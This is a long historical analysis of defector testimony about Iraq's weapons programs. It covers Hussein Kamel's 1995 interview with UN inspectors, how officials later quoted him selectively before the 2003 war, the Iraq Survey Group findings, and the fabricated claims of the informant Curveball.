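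Fear of what Kamel might reveal explains the reversal better than anything else. Sanctions had been hurting Iraq for years, and in July it had responded with an ultimatum rather than a confession. UNSCOM reported no new discovery between the false declaration of 4 August and the admission of 17 August. Ekeus remembered Aziz telephoning in a panic and begging him to visit Baghdad before Amman. Ekeus gave this account eight years later, but General Amer's letter of 13 August is consistent with it.

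Kamel's flight helped the inspectors most with chemical weapons and missiles, the two areas where they had thought they were nearly done. In the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 17 December, UNSCOM maintained that the August disclosures had confirmed what it had long believed about the biological program and the nerve agent VX, but conceded that its work would have taken much longer without them. The claim that they confirmed its beliefs is fair for biology but doubtful for VX. In June UNSCOM had been confident that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's chemical weapons and had essentially finished accounting for the missiles. The farm documents then led it to conclude that Iraq had made VX on an industrial scale, and the new admissions about engines upset the missile count.

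### The interview in Amman

Four men met with Kamel for about three hours, starting at 7:50 p.m. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* lists them as Ekeus, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA, Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM and a member of the Jordanian royal court, who interpreted. Kamel spoke in Arabic and Smidovich took notes.

The note is a questioner's English summary of an interpreter's translation of Kamel's Arabic, although the Los Angeles Times called it a transcript. It is therefore unreliable on points that depend on a tense or a pronoun. In the note, Kamel often switches between "we" and "they" when he talks about Iraqi weapons work, and the reader cannot tell whether he was distancing himself or the interpreter was translating loosely. The interpreter also served the king who was sheltering Kamel, and at one point added his own opinion about Iraq and Iran. Nothing in the note suggests that the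 interpreter distorted the answers, but Kamel knew that the king would hear everything he said.

Ekeus began the discussion of biological weapons by explaining a diagram of the Iraqi program, so Kamel learned what the inspectors believed before he answered any questions about it. Many of the questions that followed also contained the answers.

| Subject | What the inspectors put to Kamel | His reply |
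|---|---|---|
| Head of the early research | The name Hindawi, after he said he had forgotten it | Yes |
| Bombs | That Iraq had filled aerial bombs in December 1990 | Yes, at Muthanna, the main chemical weapons site |
| Type of bomb | Two model names | He remembered only that the munitions were fibreglass |
| Missile warheads | Whether there were any | Yes, "but very few" |
| Number of warheads | "25?" | Yes |
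| Production at Fudaliyah | That it had happened | Yes |
| Crop diseases | That some agents were meant for wheat | Yes, since the war with Iran |
| Fungal toxins | Whether Iraq had worked on them | He did not remember medical terms |
| Ebola and haemorrhagic fevers | Whether Iraq had researched them | Yes, but he did not recall medical names |

The exchange about the number of warheads shows how a leading question can weaken testimony as evidence. Iraqi officials had given Ekeus the figure of 25 five days earlier. Kamel and Baghdad were enemies by then, so if Ekeus had asked how many warheads there were and Kamel had answered 25, the match would have been valuable. Because Ekeus supplied the number, Kamel's "yes" added almost nothing to what Baghdad had already said, and the only description of the quantity in Kamel's own words was "very few."

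His answer about Ebola did more damage. In 2003 the Los Angeles Times reported that Kamel had said Iraq experimented with the virus, but he had only said yes to a question and added that he could not recall the names. Iraq's own list of the viruses it had worked on did not include Ebola. It did include haemorrhagic conjunctivitis, an eye infection, and a man with no medical vocabulary might have confused the two when he heard "haemorrhagic" through an interpreter. He might also have been remembering work he had wanted done. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) reported that in December 1990 one Iraqi scientist told another that Kamel wanted him to work on "more dangerous" viruses. The group found no evidence that the program had added any.

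Kamel did not agree with everything he was told. He said that Iraq's centrifuges for enriching uranium needed only 20 kilowatts, and he insisted on that figure when Zifferero suggested that he meant megawatts. He said that a document Zifferero showed him was forged, and he called Khidhir Hamza, a scientist connected with it, a "professional liar". He also denied that Iraq had ordered a crash project after August 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel, although Iraq itself had admitted this. His denial is hard to believe because Iraq had nothing to gain by inventing the project, and Kamel may have wanted to avoid blame for it.

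Kamel was most useful on missiles, about which he volunteered a good deal. He told Smidovich about an engine design that could power a missile 3,000 kilometres, and about warheads that separated successfully from the missile in flight. In late September, after Kamel had spoken, Iraq disclosed designs for missiles with that range and successful tests of a separation system. UNSCOM thought that Iraq had regarded these as critical secrets and had withheld them for more than four years. Kamel's account may not have forced the disclosure, since the farm boxes also held papers from the missile projects.

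Kamel also said the Special Guards, one of Saddam's security forces, were hiding two Scud launchers, one of them in pieces. He said the launchers were in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear program, and that Saddam's son Qusay knew where. He admitted he had no precise information, so his claim was a lead rather than an eyewitness account. Neither of UNSCOM's next two reports to the Security Council mentions finding the launchers.

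Some of what Kamel said was wrong or incomplete. He said there had been no flight tests of chemical warheads, then said he might have forgotten one. Iraq later admitted to three. He said most of the anthrax work took place at a vaccine plant at Dora, but Iraq told UNSCOM that Dora had produced botulinum toxin and that most of the anthrax came from Al Hakam. Iraq's declaration of March 1995 had admitted only laboratory production of VX. Kamel went further and said Iraq had put the agent in bombs near the end of the war with Iran. But he also said the program ended then, and the documents convinced UNSCOM that it had continued until December 1990.

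### "Nothing remained"

Smidovich asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and agents. Kamel replied that nothing remained. Smidovich asked whether this had happened before or after inspections began, and Kamel said after. When Smidovich objected that inspectors had found no traces, Kamel said, "it was done before you came in," and added that they had found the burial place. Asked about the place, he said it had happened in the month the inspectors arrived and he could not remember the details.

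The three answers contradict one another, but they may not be lies. Iraqi officials told UNSCOM that someone had given the order orally in May or June 1991, and none of them could remember the exact date either. UNSCOM's first chemical inspection began on 9 June. Four years later, someone could describe the same few weeks as before, during or after the inspectors' arrival, depending on which team he had in mind. The answers do not help date the destruction, and they suggest that Kamel had not been there.

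Later that evening he made a broader claim that became important in the dispute before the 2003 war. He said that he had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons and that Iraq had destroyed its biological, chemical, missile and nuclear weapons. He said no missiles were left, but Iraq had kept the blueprints and moulds for making more. It had also kept the two launchers, which he described as a first step towards returning to production.

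To support this, Kamel sent for a companion, Major Ezzeddin, who said that two missile moulds had been hidden on his own farm until they were removed in 1992. Ezzeddin had first-hand knowledge, unlike Kamel on the launchers, but he depended on Kamel and did not know what happened to the moulds after 1992.

The last exchange about weapons is difficult to interpret. Smidovich asked why Iraq had kept some of its missiles and chemical weapons while destroying all the biological ones. Kamel did not deny that Iraq had kept some. He answered that missiles and chemical weapons were "real weapons" and that Iraq's main worry had been Iran, then said that this was enough for today. Nobody asked which weapons he meant. They may have been the ones that Iraq had declared in 1991 and left for the inspectors to destroy.

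In August 1995 UNSCOM had good evidence for only half of Kamel's account. The farm documents, many of them about production methods, showed that Iraq had preserved its knowledge. For the other half, that it had destroyed its weapons, UNSCOM had mostly Iraqi assurances, and it had just learned how unreliable these could be. Iraq had declared that it destroyed 89 missiles in 1991 when the true figure was 83, and had inflated the number to hide its work on engines. In late August Iraqi officials showed inspectors a site where they said they had blown up the biological warheads, and then changed their story. Kamel's agreement with Baghdad about the destruction added some support, because he was now free to contradict it. But he had been a minister in that government until two weeks earlier, and some of what he knew may have come from the same reports as its account.

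### Who hid the papers

Baghdad explained the documents at the farm by saying that Kamel had hidden the information on his own. Aziz told Ekeus on 17 August that Iraq's senior leaders had not known about it. In Amman, Kamel called this a joke, and said the same of the claims that he was a CIA agent and that the documents had been at his farm.

Once UNSCOM had the boxes, Iraqi officials gave it another account. They said that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack up their important documents, and that men from the special security organisations had then collected the documents without written orders or receipts. UNSCOM inspectors later said in a briefing, published as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Documents*, that Iraq's story about its papers was "ever changing and often self-contradictory".

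A third version, in Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003), is that Kamel smuggled tons of documents out of Iraq. This is probably a confused account of the documents at the farm, which were still outside Baghdad almost two weeks after he left. An Iraqi general directed the inspectors to them.

The least believable part of Baghdad's story is that Aziz did not know. In May he had offered to settle the biological question on a timetable, which he could hardly have done if he thought there was nothing to reveal. In February, Saddam and his closest advisers had discussed the biological file and how Ekeus might interpret it, according to the archive's summary of the Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995). Ekeus said in 2003 that he had never believed the farm story and that the Iraqis were trying to make Kamel less useful to him.

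But Kamel's denial is not convincing either. The documents came from sites in the industries he had run, and he told the inspectors himself that hiding sites was "the strategy" and that people in the military industries had been asked to take documents home. Most likely, concealment was government policy, Kamel helped to carry it out, and his former colleagues blamed him for all of it once he had left. Whether he ever used the chicken house is unclear. UNSCOM's chronology says only that he had "ostensibly" hidden the papers there.

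The documents were useful regardless of who had hidden them, because UNSCOM used them to extract admissions about VX that were very damaging to Iraq. But Iraqi officials had controlled the boxes until 20 August, and UNSCOM noticed that the headquarters files of the military industries and the archives of the defence ministry were missing.

### Access and motives

Kamel had been minister of industry and head of the Military Industrialisation Corporation, the state body behind most of the weapons programs. In those posts he would have known which projects existed, who led them and what orders they received. He was much less involved in laboratory work and testing. He told Smidovich that he had never attended a weapons test, and he could not name most of the germs.

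Kamel had direct knowledge of only part of what he claimed about destruction. He could say firsthand that he had ordered the chemical weapons destroyed, but he would have relied on subordinates to learn whether every unit had obeyed. Qusay and his officers were responsible for whatever the presidential security services had kept, and Kamel's vagueness about the launchers suggests that they did not tell him everything.

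Kamel gave Fischer high-minded reasons for leaving, among them Iraq's wars, debts and executions. He also had personal reasons. He was feuding with Saddam's elder son, Uday, who by Kamel's account opened fire at a party on the night Kamel left. People who knew Kamel told the Los Angeles Times that he wanted to rule Iraq one day, and the Iraqi intelligence officers who wrote about him in late August thought so too. They noted that Saddam had placed Kamel's industries under a financial audit, that Kamel had failed to win a post in the party leadership, and that the security services had begun watching him. The officers were writing secretly for colleagues, so this was not propaganda, but they had to please Saddam, and they also believed that King Hussein and the Americans had arranged the defection.

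These motives are a reason to distrust what Kamel said about himself. He told Ekeus that he was a "doer" who had taken no part in the regime's wrongdoing, and that he had decided to disclose everything. When Fischer asked about the massacres of Shi'ites and Kurds in 1991, Kamel said that some small Republican Guard units had put down the revolts. Fischer asked whether he had been involved, and he replied that he had been in charge of the Republican Guard. Kamel hoped for Western support, and admitting that he had led the concealment would have embarrassed him, so his denial of it deserves little weight.

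The same motives gave Kamel less reason to claim that the weapons were gone. If he wanted American help to replace Saddam, reporting a hidden arsenal would have served him better. The claim did let him take credit for ordering the destruction, and a future ruler of Iraq would have wanted sanctions to end. But in the same conversation he told the inspectors that Iraq was keeping launchers, blueprints and moulds, which was unlikely to help end sanctions. On balance, the claim went against his most obvious interest, which makes it more believable than his account of who had hidden the papers.

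### His return and death

Ekeus closed the interview by suggesting that he and Kamel might meet again once UNSCOM had studied the farm documents. He recalled that Kamel had no following among Iraqi exiles and that officials and journalists stopped visiting him over the following months. In September Kamel had told Fischer that the regime would spend Iraq's entire budget to eliminate him. Saddam later promised to forgive him if he came home, and Ekeus thought Kamel came to believe that he would escape with only a beating because he was the father of Saddam's grandchildren.

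In February 1996 Kamel and his brother drove back to Iraq with their families. According to the Los Angeles Times, armed men met them just across the border and put the women and children into separate cars. Iraqi media reported that relatives from the brothers' own tribe, dishonoured by the defection, killed both men in a gunfight at a house. Asia Times blamed Saddam's secret services. After Kamel's death, UNSCOM could no longer ask him when the weapons had been destroyed or how he knew.

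## What became of Kamel's statement that the weapons were destroyed

After Kamel's death, the note of the Amman interview was the fullest record of what he had told the inspectors, and UNSCOM kept it confidential. Over the next seven years, American and British leaders cited him as proof that Iraq hid its weapons, but in their best-known speeches on Iraq they left out his statement that the country had destroyed them. Kamel had also told CNN in September 1995 that Iraq no longer had any weapons of mass destruction.

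### Kamel in the speeches

In February 1998 President Bill Clinton was preparing the public for possible air strikes. He told an audience at the Pentagon that Kamel had revealed Iraq was still hiding weapons, missiles and the capacity to build many more. Kamel had described the capacity, but he had told the inspectors there was "not a single missile left".

On 26 August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney told a veterans' organisation that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction (National Security Archive, 2013). He recalled, roughly correctly, that inspectors had been about to close their chemical and missile files in 1995 when Kamel defected, and that the farm documents turned up within days. He then said that Saddam had resumed his efforts to acquire nuclear weapons, and that first-hand testimony from defectors, including Saddam's son-in-law Kamel, showed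 this.

Kamel had left Iraq seven years before Cheney's speech. When Zifferero asked him in Amman whether any nuclear work was continuing, he answered, "no, but blueprints are still there on microfiches." According to UNSCOM's note, Kamel also said that people digging at a site called Sodash had found buried equipment from an old enrichment project, whose own site no longer existed. He had first mentioned a new project at Sodash, and the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* summarises this as a nuclear project unknown to inspectors, which might seem to support Cheney. But Kamel's explanation describes hidden remains, and is at most an ambiguous hint of new work.

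President Bush and Colin Powell were more careful. In a speech in Cincinnati on 7 October 2002, Bush said that Iraq had not admitted making more than 30,000 litres of anthrax and other agents until the head of its military industries defected. He added that inspectors thought the true amount was two to four times that, and he called this a massive stockpile that nobody had accounted for. On 5 February 2003, Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had not admitted producing four tons of VX until Kamel's defection led inspectors to documents.

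Bush and Powell both relied on Kamel's defection in their speeches but didn't mention his statement that the weapons were destroyed. What they said about the past was mostly accurate, but a listener would naturally have assumed that Kamel, who ran the programs, believed the stocks still existed. Bush and Powell may not have known that he had said otherwise, although the CIA, which helped prepare both speeches, had itself questioned Kamel.

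### The Newsweek report and the CIA's denial

On 24 February 2003, less than a month before the invasion, Newsweek published the rest of Kamel's account. Barry's *The Defector's Secrets* reported that Kamel had told UN inspectors that Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, and the missiles to deliver them, after the Gulf War. Barry had obtained the UN note. He also reported that Kamel had told the CIA and MI6 the same story, and that a military aide who defected with him had supported it.

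According to Barry's sources, the inspectors kept the statement quiet because Saddam did not know how much Kamel had revealed, and they hoped to bluff him into disclosing more. That was a sensible tactic in 1995, and publishing would also have given Iraq an argument for lifting sanctions before anyone could check whether the statement was true. The case for secrecy was much weaker once governments were publicly citing Kamel to argue for war.

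The CIA had not answered Barry's request for comment, but on the day the story appeared its spokesman, Bill Harlow, told Reuters, "It is incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue," as Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed Its Wmds* (2003) reported. Two days later Glen Rangwala, a Cambridge academic, put a copy of the note online, and by April the UN had released it. So the denial was wrong about what Kamel had told the inspectors. It might still be right about what he told the CIA, whose records of the interview would settle the matter but remain secret. Even if Kamel did tell three services the same thing, repeating his account would show that he was consistent but would not corroborate it.

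The report changed little at first. On 25 February, the day after it appeared, Prime Minister Tony Blair told the House of Commons that the world had discovered Iraq's offensive biological weapons only after Kamel defected.

Barry's article was itself slightly inaccurate about the note. He wrote that Iraq had preserved its technical papers because, in Kamel's words, "It is the first step to return to production." In the note, Kamel says this when Smidovich asks why Iraq had kept two missile launchers. The change is small, but it presents a remark about two launchers as the reason Iraq kept the whole hidden archive.

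### The case for doubting him

A sceptic had good grounds for rejecting Kamel's statement. Iraq had been lying to inspectors since 1991. It had kept no usable proof of the destruction, so an honest official and a lying one would have told the same story with equally little evidence. Kamel had also run the programs and helped to hide them. According to Barry, he claimed that Ekeus's Arabic translator had been an Iraqi agent reporting to him. He would therefore have known which claims the inspectors could not test.

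Ekeus, who had heard Kamel in person, told Andrew Gilligan of the BBC shortly before the war that he did not believe Kamel. Iraq had never proved that it had destroyed many of its biological weapons and some of its chemical ones, he said, and stocks of growth medium were still missing. He softened his view in April 2003, telling the Los Angeles Times that many weapons had survived the period Kamel described, but that Kamel might have believed what he said.

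Kamel's own testimony was also a reason to take only limited comfort from the destruction of the old weapons, because Iraq could make new ones if it had kept the blueprints, the moulds and the scientists. He knew nothing about events after August 1995, and from December 1998 there were no inspectors in Iraq to notice new production. A reader could therefore have believed every word in the note and still thought in 2002 that Iraq was armed. This is the best defence of the officials who disregarded his statement, but it is an equally strong reason not to cite him as a witness to Iraq's programs at the time.

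### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group spent more than a year searching sites, reading captured papers and questioning detained officials. Its findings, reported in autumn 2004, supported most of what Kamel had said about the weapons.

| Kamel's claim in 1995 | The group's findings |
|---|---|
| Iraq had destroyed all its chemical weapons | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, and there were no credible signs of later production. A small number of old, abandoned munitions remained |
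| Nothing remained of the biological weapons | Iraq appeared to have destroyed them in 1991 and 1992, but the group could not document that it had destroyed everything. Some seed stocks of bacteria survived |
| No missiles were left | The group found no evidence that Iraq kept Scud-type missiles after 1991 |
| Nuclear work had stopped | Saddam ended the program in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it |
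| Iraq had kept its technical knowledge | Iraq had tried to preserve expertise, but its ability to build a nuclear weapon decayed |

Mahmud Faraj Bilal, a former deputy head of the chemical program, told the group that Saddam ordered him to destroy all hidden chemical and biological materials after an especially intrusive nuclear inspection in late June 1991, according to a passage of its report reproduced in emptywheel's *Scientist Who Destroyed Iraq's Chemical Weapons the Last to Be Freed* (2012). This fits the first of Kamel's three answers about timing, that the destruction happened after inspections began. It fits less well with Kamel's claim that he ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. Kamel may have passed on Saddam's order, since he told Time's *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime* that he became defence minister just after the revolts of 1991, but "I ordered" still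 overstated his role.

Bilal was a prisoner when he spoke to the group and had a strong incentive to say that the weapons were gone. But he had carried out the work himself, so his knowledge did not depend on Kamel, and the searchers found no stockpile to contradict him. CIA reviewers later made a stronger version of this argument. According to Kerr's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*, they reasoned that hiding an arsenal on the necessary scale would have left at least some incidental mention in Iraq's captured files, and none had appeared. This absence of evidence was far more informative in 2006 than in 2002 because Americans by then held the archives.

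Kamel's claim about retained knowledge also received some unusually direct support. In Amman he said that staff had taken documents home, and he named a scientist called Ubeidi as one of two people with a great deal of information on microfiches. This was almost certainly Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge project. In June 2003 Obeidi gave the Americans centrifuge drawings and parts that he had buried in his Baghdad garden.

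The two hidden launchers Kamel described remain the weakest part of the account. If Iraq had no Scud-type missiles, the launchers would have had nothing to fire. The group's findings also cannot show that Kamel knew everything he got right. He may have been accurate partly because he trusted subordinates' reports that happened to be true.

### How disclosure came to look like concealment

*Misreading Intentions*, a secret paper from January 2006, is the CIA's most candid explanation of why analysts had disbelieved Iraq. The National Security Archive (2012) requested it after seeing a reference to it in a Senate report, and received a heavily redacted copy almost six years later.

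In passages printed by Time, the reviewers say that Iraq's leaders panicked when the 1991 inspections proved more intrusive than expected, secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared, and got rid of the evidence. The reviewers add that in 1995, fearing what Kamel might expose, the leaders decided they could no longer sustain widespread deception under sanctions and adopted a policy of disclosure and better cooperation. The Senate report, as Kerr quotes it, called the handover of documents "a genuine attempt to come clean", though Iraq also tried to save face, apparently by blaming Kamel.

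These two decisions are easy to confuse. For example, James Walsh, in WBUR's *Iran Is Not Iraq, But It Could Be* (2012), writes that Saddam shut the programs down and destroyed the evidence after Kamel left. The Survey Group put the main destruction four years earlier. The main change in 1995 was in how much Iraq was willing to admit.

Analysts abroad saw only the admissions. Iraq had sworn that it was hiding nothing, then disclosed filled warheads and more than half a million pages of documents. Analysts already called this pattern "cheat and retreat": Iraq lied until it was caught, gave up what it could no longer hide and kept the rest. In August 1995 a real change of policy would have looked much the same, because a government that starts telling the truth also has to reveal things it previously denied. The disclosures were poor evidence for either explanation over the other, but analysts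 took them as strong evidence of continued cheating. According to the CIA paper, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?*, Iraq's later attempts to settle the matter "reinvigorated the hunt for concealed WMD".

From then on, Iraq had almost no way to make a true denial believable. In December 2002 it gave the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages denying that it possessed banned weapons. Its accounting had gaps. The central denial was correct, but American officials treated it as another lie. The CIA's reviewers conceded that analysts had not spent enough time on the possibility that Iraq had changed, and that what it was saying by the end of 1995 was mostly accurate.

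Some of the analysts' caution came from having underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the Gulf War, a mistake they were determined not to repeat. In a 2016 essay on the Brookings website, Kenneth Pollack, a former Gulf analyst at the CIA, recalled watching technical analysts underestimate the program.

The full title of the agency's review of its own work, *Iraq's Reaction to Inspections Created Picture of Deception*, puts a good deal of the responsibility on Baghdad. Iraq deserves much of it. Its record of lying was a reason to give its denials little weight, but analysts went further and treated a denial as a sign of hidden weapons.

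### Why Baghdad kept behaving as if it had something to hide

Captured records and later interviews help explain the behaviour that foreign analysts misread. Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that Iraq's leaders believed continued denial would keep sanctions in place, but that revealing more would prove they had lied and so also make the lifting of sanctions unlikely. The reaction to the 1995 disclosures seemed to confirm this. Kerr reports that the closer scrutiny that followed led Saddam to see the accusations as a pretext for removing him.

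Braut-Hegghammer also found that the regime had trouble controlling its own people. According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar she gave, Iraqi officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. An official who had hidden papers for four years could reasonably fear punishment for producing them late, and his evasions would have looked like government policy to an inspector.

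Steve Coll's book *The Achilles Trap* (2024) draws on recordings of Saddam's private meetings. In PBS's *The Achilles Trap offers a new look at Saddam Hussein's relationship*, Coll says that Saddam mistakenly thought the CIA was omniscient and therefore knew he had no such weapons. On that view, the accusations were a game, and Saddam had little reason to try harder to disprove them. Kamel's testimony would have strengthened this belief, because Saddam had to assume that his son-in-law had told the Americans whatever he knew.

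There is less agreement about whether Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. He told the FBI in 2004 that fear of Iran was a main reason he had been deceptive about his weapons, which suggests a deliberate bluff. But the CIA retrospective, according to Kerr, found no evidence that he had made "a concerted effort to maintain the illusion of WMD" for local adversaries. The retrospective is more persuasive on whether he planned a bluff, since a captive ruler might prefer to present a disastrous muddle as strategy. He could still have welcomed Iran's uncertainty without having deliberately created it.

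### Reliability and selection

It is reasonable to believe one part of a witness's account and doubt another. In 1995 the evidence was much stronger for Kamel's claim about retained knowledge than for his claim that the weapons were destroyed. Officials could still have told the public that Kamel made the second claim and explained why the government did not believe it. The public could then have weighed those reasons against the fact that the claim was contrary to Kamel's most obvious interest.

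Leaving the statement out denied them that chance. People who hear only the incriminating part of a witness's testimony can be misled even if the witness is truthful, so this problem was separate from Kamel's reliability. Cheney's nuclear claim was worse because it attributed to Kamel something he had denied when the inspectors asked him.

The same note could also support very different headlines. Newsweek reported in a subheading that a defector had said Iraq had "not abandoned its WMD ambitions", while Democracy Now! reported in its headline that he had said Iraq destroyed its weapons. Kamel had said both, and neither headline mentioned that his knowledge of Iraq ended in August 1995.

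## Curveball and his German handlers

The informant code-named Curveball said that Iraq had begun planning germ factories on trucks in 1995, and that he had helped assemble one in 1997. According to a Der Spiegel series quoted by The American Prospect, Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had also questioned Kamel, who said that nothing remained. But Kamel's testimony could not refute Curveball's claims about what Iraq had done after Kamel left.

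### From the refugee centre to the BND

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, a chemical engineer from Baghdad, landed in Munich on a tourist visa in November 1999 and applied for asylum. The fullest press account of his case, the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* (2005), draws on interviews with about 30 current and former intelligence officials. It says he first told immigration officers that he had embezzled Iraqi government money and would face prison or worse if he returned.

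The Germans sent Janabi to Zirndorf, a refugee centre near Nuremberg, where he joined a long line of Iraqis waiting for visas. Der Spiegel reported a rumour in the camp that the BND's branch office, just outside the gates, was an easy way out. The World's *Curveball’s intelligence* (2013) likewise describes useful information as a way to get to the front of the line. At Zirndorf, Janabi changed his story and said he had led a team that equipped trucks to grow deadly germs.

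The change should have made the BND wary, though it did not prove that he was lying. A real weapons engineer might well hide his work from an immigration officer and admit it later to someone he trusted. The right response was to check his background, but according to the Los Angeles Times, neither the BND nor its American partner, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), did so. They had good reason to be suspicious. A former DIA official who had helped to debrief about 50 Iraqi émigrés in Germany said that most of what the émigrés offered was "garbage".

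The BND gave Janabi two case officers and a team of chemists, biologists and other experts, who questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. The BND sent summaries to the DIA, which turned them into almost 100 reports.

### The trucks and the accident

Janabi said that Iraq's military industries, which Kamel then headed, had recruited him from Baghdad University in 1994. He said he went to work the next year for Rihab Taha, a British-trained microbiologist who had helped lead Iraq's germ-weapons program before the Gulf War. By his account, she was planning mobile production units that inspectors would not be able to find, with a farm program to raise crop yields as cover. Janabi worked at the Chemical Engineering and Design Center in central Baghdad.

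Curveball named six sites but said he had visited only Djerf al-Naddaf, a run-down group of warehouses about ten miles southeast of Baghdad. He said he had helped assemble one truck-mounted unit there in July 1997. He gave the BND dimensions and temperature ranges, sketched the equipment and named more than a dozen co-workers. He also helped his questioners build a scale model of the site, which showed trucks entering and leaving a two-storey building at either end.

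His most alarming claim was that an accident at Djerf al-Naddaf in 1998 had killed 12 technicians. Accounts differ on whether he said he had seen it. The WMD Commission states that he claimed to have been there, but the BND officer who supervised the case told the Los Angeles Times that Janabi had only heard rumours and gave "a third-hand account".

The BND's version is hard to reconcile with its decision in May 2000 to let an American doctor test Janabi's blood for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. There would have been little point in testing a man who had only heard a rumour. The test result was inconclusive.

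A misunderstanding is still possible. Janabi spoke mostly Arabic through an interpreter, with some English and later some German. The BND summarised the interviews in German, and the DIA translated the summaries into English and summarised them again. During this process, an accident he had heard about could have been recorded as one he had witnessed. The BND's transcripts might show whether this happened, but *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) reports that the BND refused to show them to the CIA.

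Janabi could not tell the BND which microbes the trucks were supposed to grow, and he had never seen them grow any. He said his job had been to test the equipment, and that it worked.

### Why specialists believed him

Janabi really had trained as a chemical engineer, and he could talk like one. He had also worked at the design centre, which had provided a cover story for Iraq's first biological program. Taha and Kamel were real people whose roles inspectors knew, and other intelligence confirmed that some of the buildings he described existed. American contractors reproduced his design and found that it worked. This was good evidence that he was an engineer who knew some of the places he talked about, but much weaker evidence that anyone had built the trucks.

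The story also matched what inspectors already suspected. In 1992 one of them had suggested in a memo that Iraq might be making germs in mobile units. UN teams raided parking lots, and in 1994, on a tip from Israeli intelligence, they stopped trucks in Baghdad marked "Tip Top Ice Cream" but found only ice cream. An American analyst told the WMD Commission that there was nothing "obviously wrong" with Janabi's information, and that it would have been logical for Iraq to switch to mobile units in 1995 to evade the inspectors.

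This match is weak evidence because Janabi could have known what the inspectors suspected. CIA officials later conceded that he had mixed facts with material from the Internet and office gossip, and a fabricator who reads the same speculation as the analysts is likely to tell them something they find plausible.

Even the gaps in his account made him seem more credible. A BND analyst explained that if Janabi had claimed expertise in biological weapons, "it would be easier to assume he was lying." This reasoning has some merit, because people who embellish often put themselves at the centre of events. But his questioners also took his technical detail as a sign of knowledge. If both detail and ignorance made him more credible, almost nothing he said could have counted against him.

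The story may have been based on real trucks, or at least on a plan for some. Records from the design centre show that in 1995 Iraqi officials considered mounting seed-handling machinery on trucks, then decided to put it in warehouses like those at Djerf al-Naddaf. The World reports that Janabi worked on a seed-processing plant near Baghdad in the 1990s. He could have described a harmless project he knew about and changed the seeds to germs in his account. That would help explain how he kept a team of scientists interested for 20 months, but nobody has shown that he did this.

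### How the story failed

Satellite pictures from 1997 showed a wall across the path that Janabi said the trucks had taken. According to the WMD Commission, two foreign services pointed this out in 2001. American analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone studying satellite pictures.

A UN team searched the site on 8 February 2003. Rocco Casagrande, a microbiologist, took samples from cracks in the floor, holes in the wall and a discarded shower basin, and found no trace of dangerous germs. This was weak evidence against Janabi's account, because the Iraqis could have cleaned the building in the more than four years since the supposed accident. The layout was harder to reconcile with his account, since there were no garage doors where he had described trucks coming and going, and the wall was solid and six feet high.

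After the invasion, investigators found his personnel file in an Iraqi government storeroom. He had told the Germans that he came first in his engineering class, but he had come last. He had been a trainee engineer, and his employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed to have started work on the trucks.

The CIA has given two dates for the end of his access. Its May 2004 notice withdrawing his reports said that he had lost his claimed access in 1995. *CIA Contact with BND Source "Curveball"*, a memorandum on the agency's first interview with him that a government panel declassified in 2017, states with certainty only that he had no direct access to Djerf al-Naddaf after May 1997. Under the later date, he could have known the warehouses for a while after his dismissal, but that date still contradicts his claim that he helped to assemble the truck there in July 1997.

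Curveball's relatives told investigators that he had spent long periods abroad between 1995 and 1999. Travel records, which the CIA obtained by January 2004, confirmed that he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. If the BND is right that he only passed on a rumour about the accident, his absence does not prove he lied about it. But the records also show that he was abroad when he claimed to have been working on the trucks.

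The people he had named as colleagues all said they knew nothing about such a project, and the supposed designers had never heard of him. Their denials alone prove little, because anyone who had built germ factories for Saddam would have had good reason to deny it to American investigators in occupied Baghdad. The personnel file and travel records deserve much more weight, because officials had compiled them for ordinary purposes and the dismissal came years before Janabi told the BND anything.

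Janabi stuck to his story after the invasion. When American troops found two trailers of equipment in 2003, he looked at photographs and said some components resembled ones he had installed. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

In March 2004 the BND finally let a CIA officer question Janabi at length. The officer, who spoke fluent German, showed him satellite pictures of the sites and went through the contradictions one by one. Janabi mumbled that he did not know, or suggested that the officer was wrong or that someone had doctored the picture. He eventually stopped answering but did not confess.

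The CIA memorandum describes Janabi's story as "well rehearsed" and says the agency could not rule out that someone had coached him. Suspicion fell on the Iraqi National Congress, an exile organisation, because Janabi had said that his brother once worked as a bodyguard for its leader. The WMD Commission reports that the CIA's post-war investigations found no connection between the organisation and his reporting. By 2004 Janabi had been telling the story for four years, which could by itself explain why it sounded rehearsed.

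### Asylum or politics

According to the CIA, Janabi lied to obtain asylum. A CIA manager responsible for relations with Germany argued in December 2002 that Janabi's reporting had improved markedly over time and then declined once he had the right to stay. The BND noticed a similar change. At first he was charming and eager to please, but as the questions became harder, he grew irritable, confused places and dates, and worried about his wife and parents in Baghdad. In 2001, after Germany granted him asylum, he refused to meet his handlers for days and then for weeks, and asked for money more often.

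The pattern fits the CIA's explanation, but it would also fit an honest refugee. Someone telling the truth has the most reason to help while his case is undecided, may remember more as his questioners learn what to ask, and eventually has nothing left to tell. The CIA's explanation is stronger because at Zirndorf Janabi replaced a story about embezzlement with one much more useful to the people who could help him.

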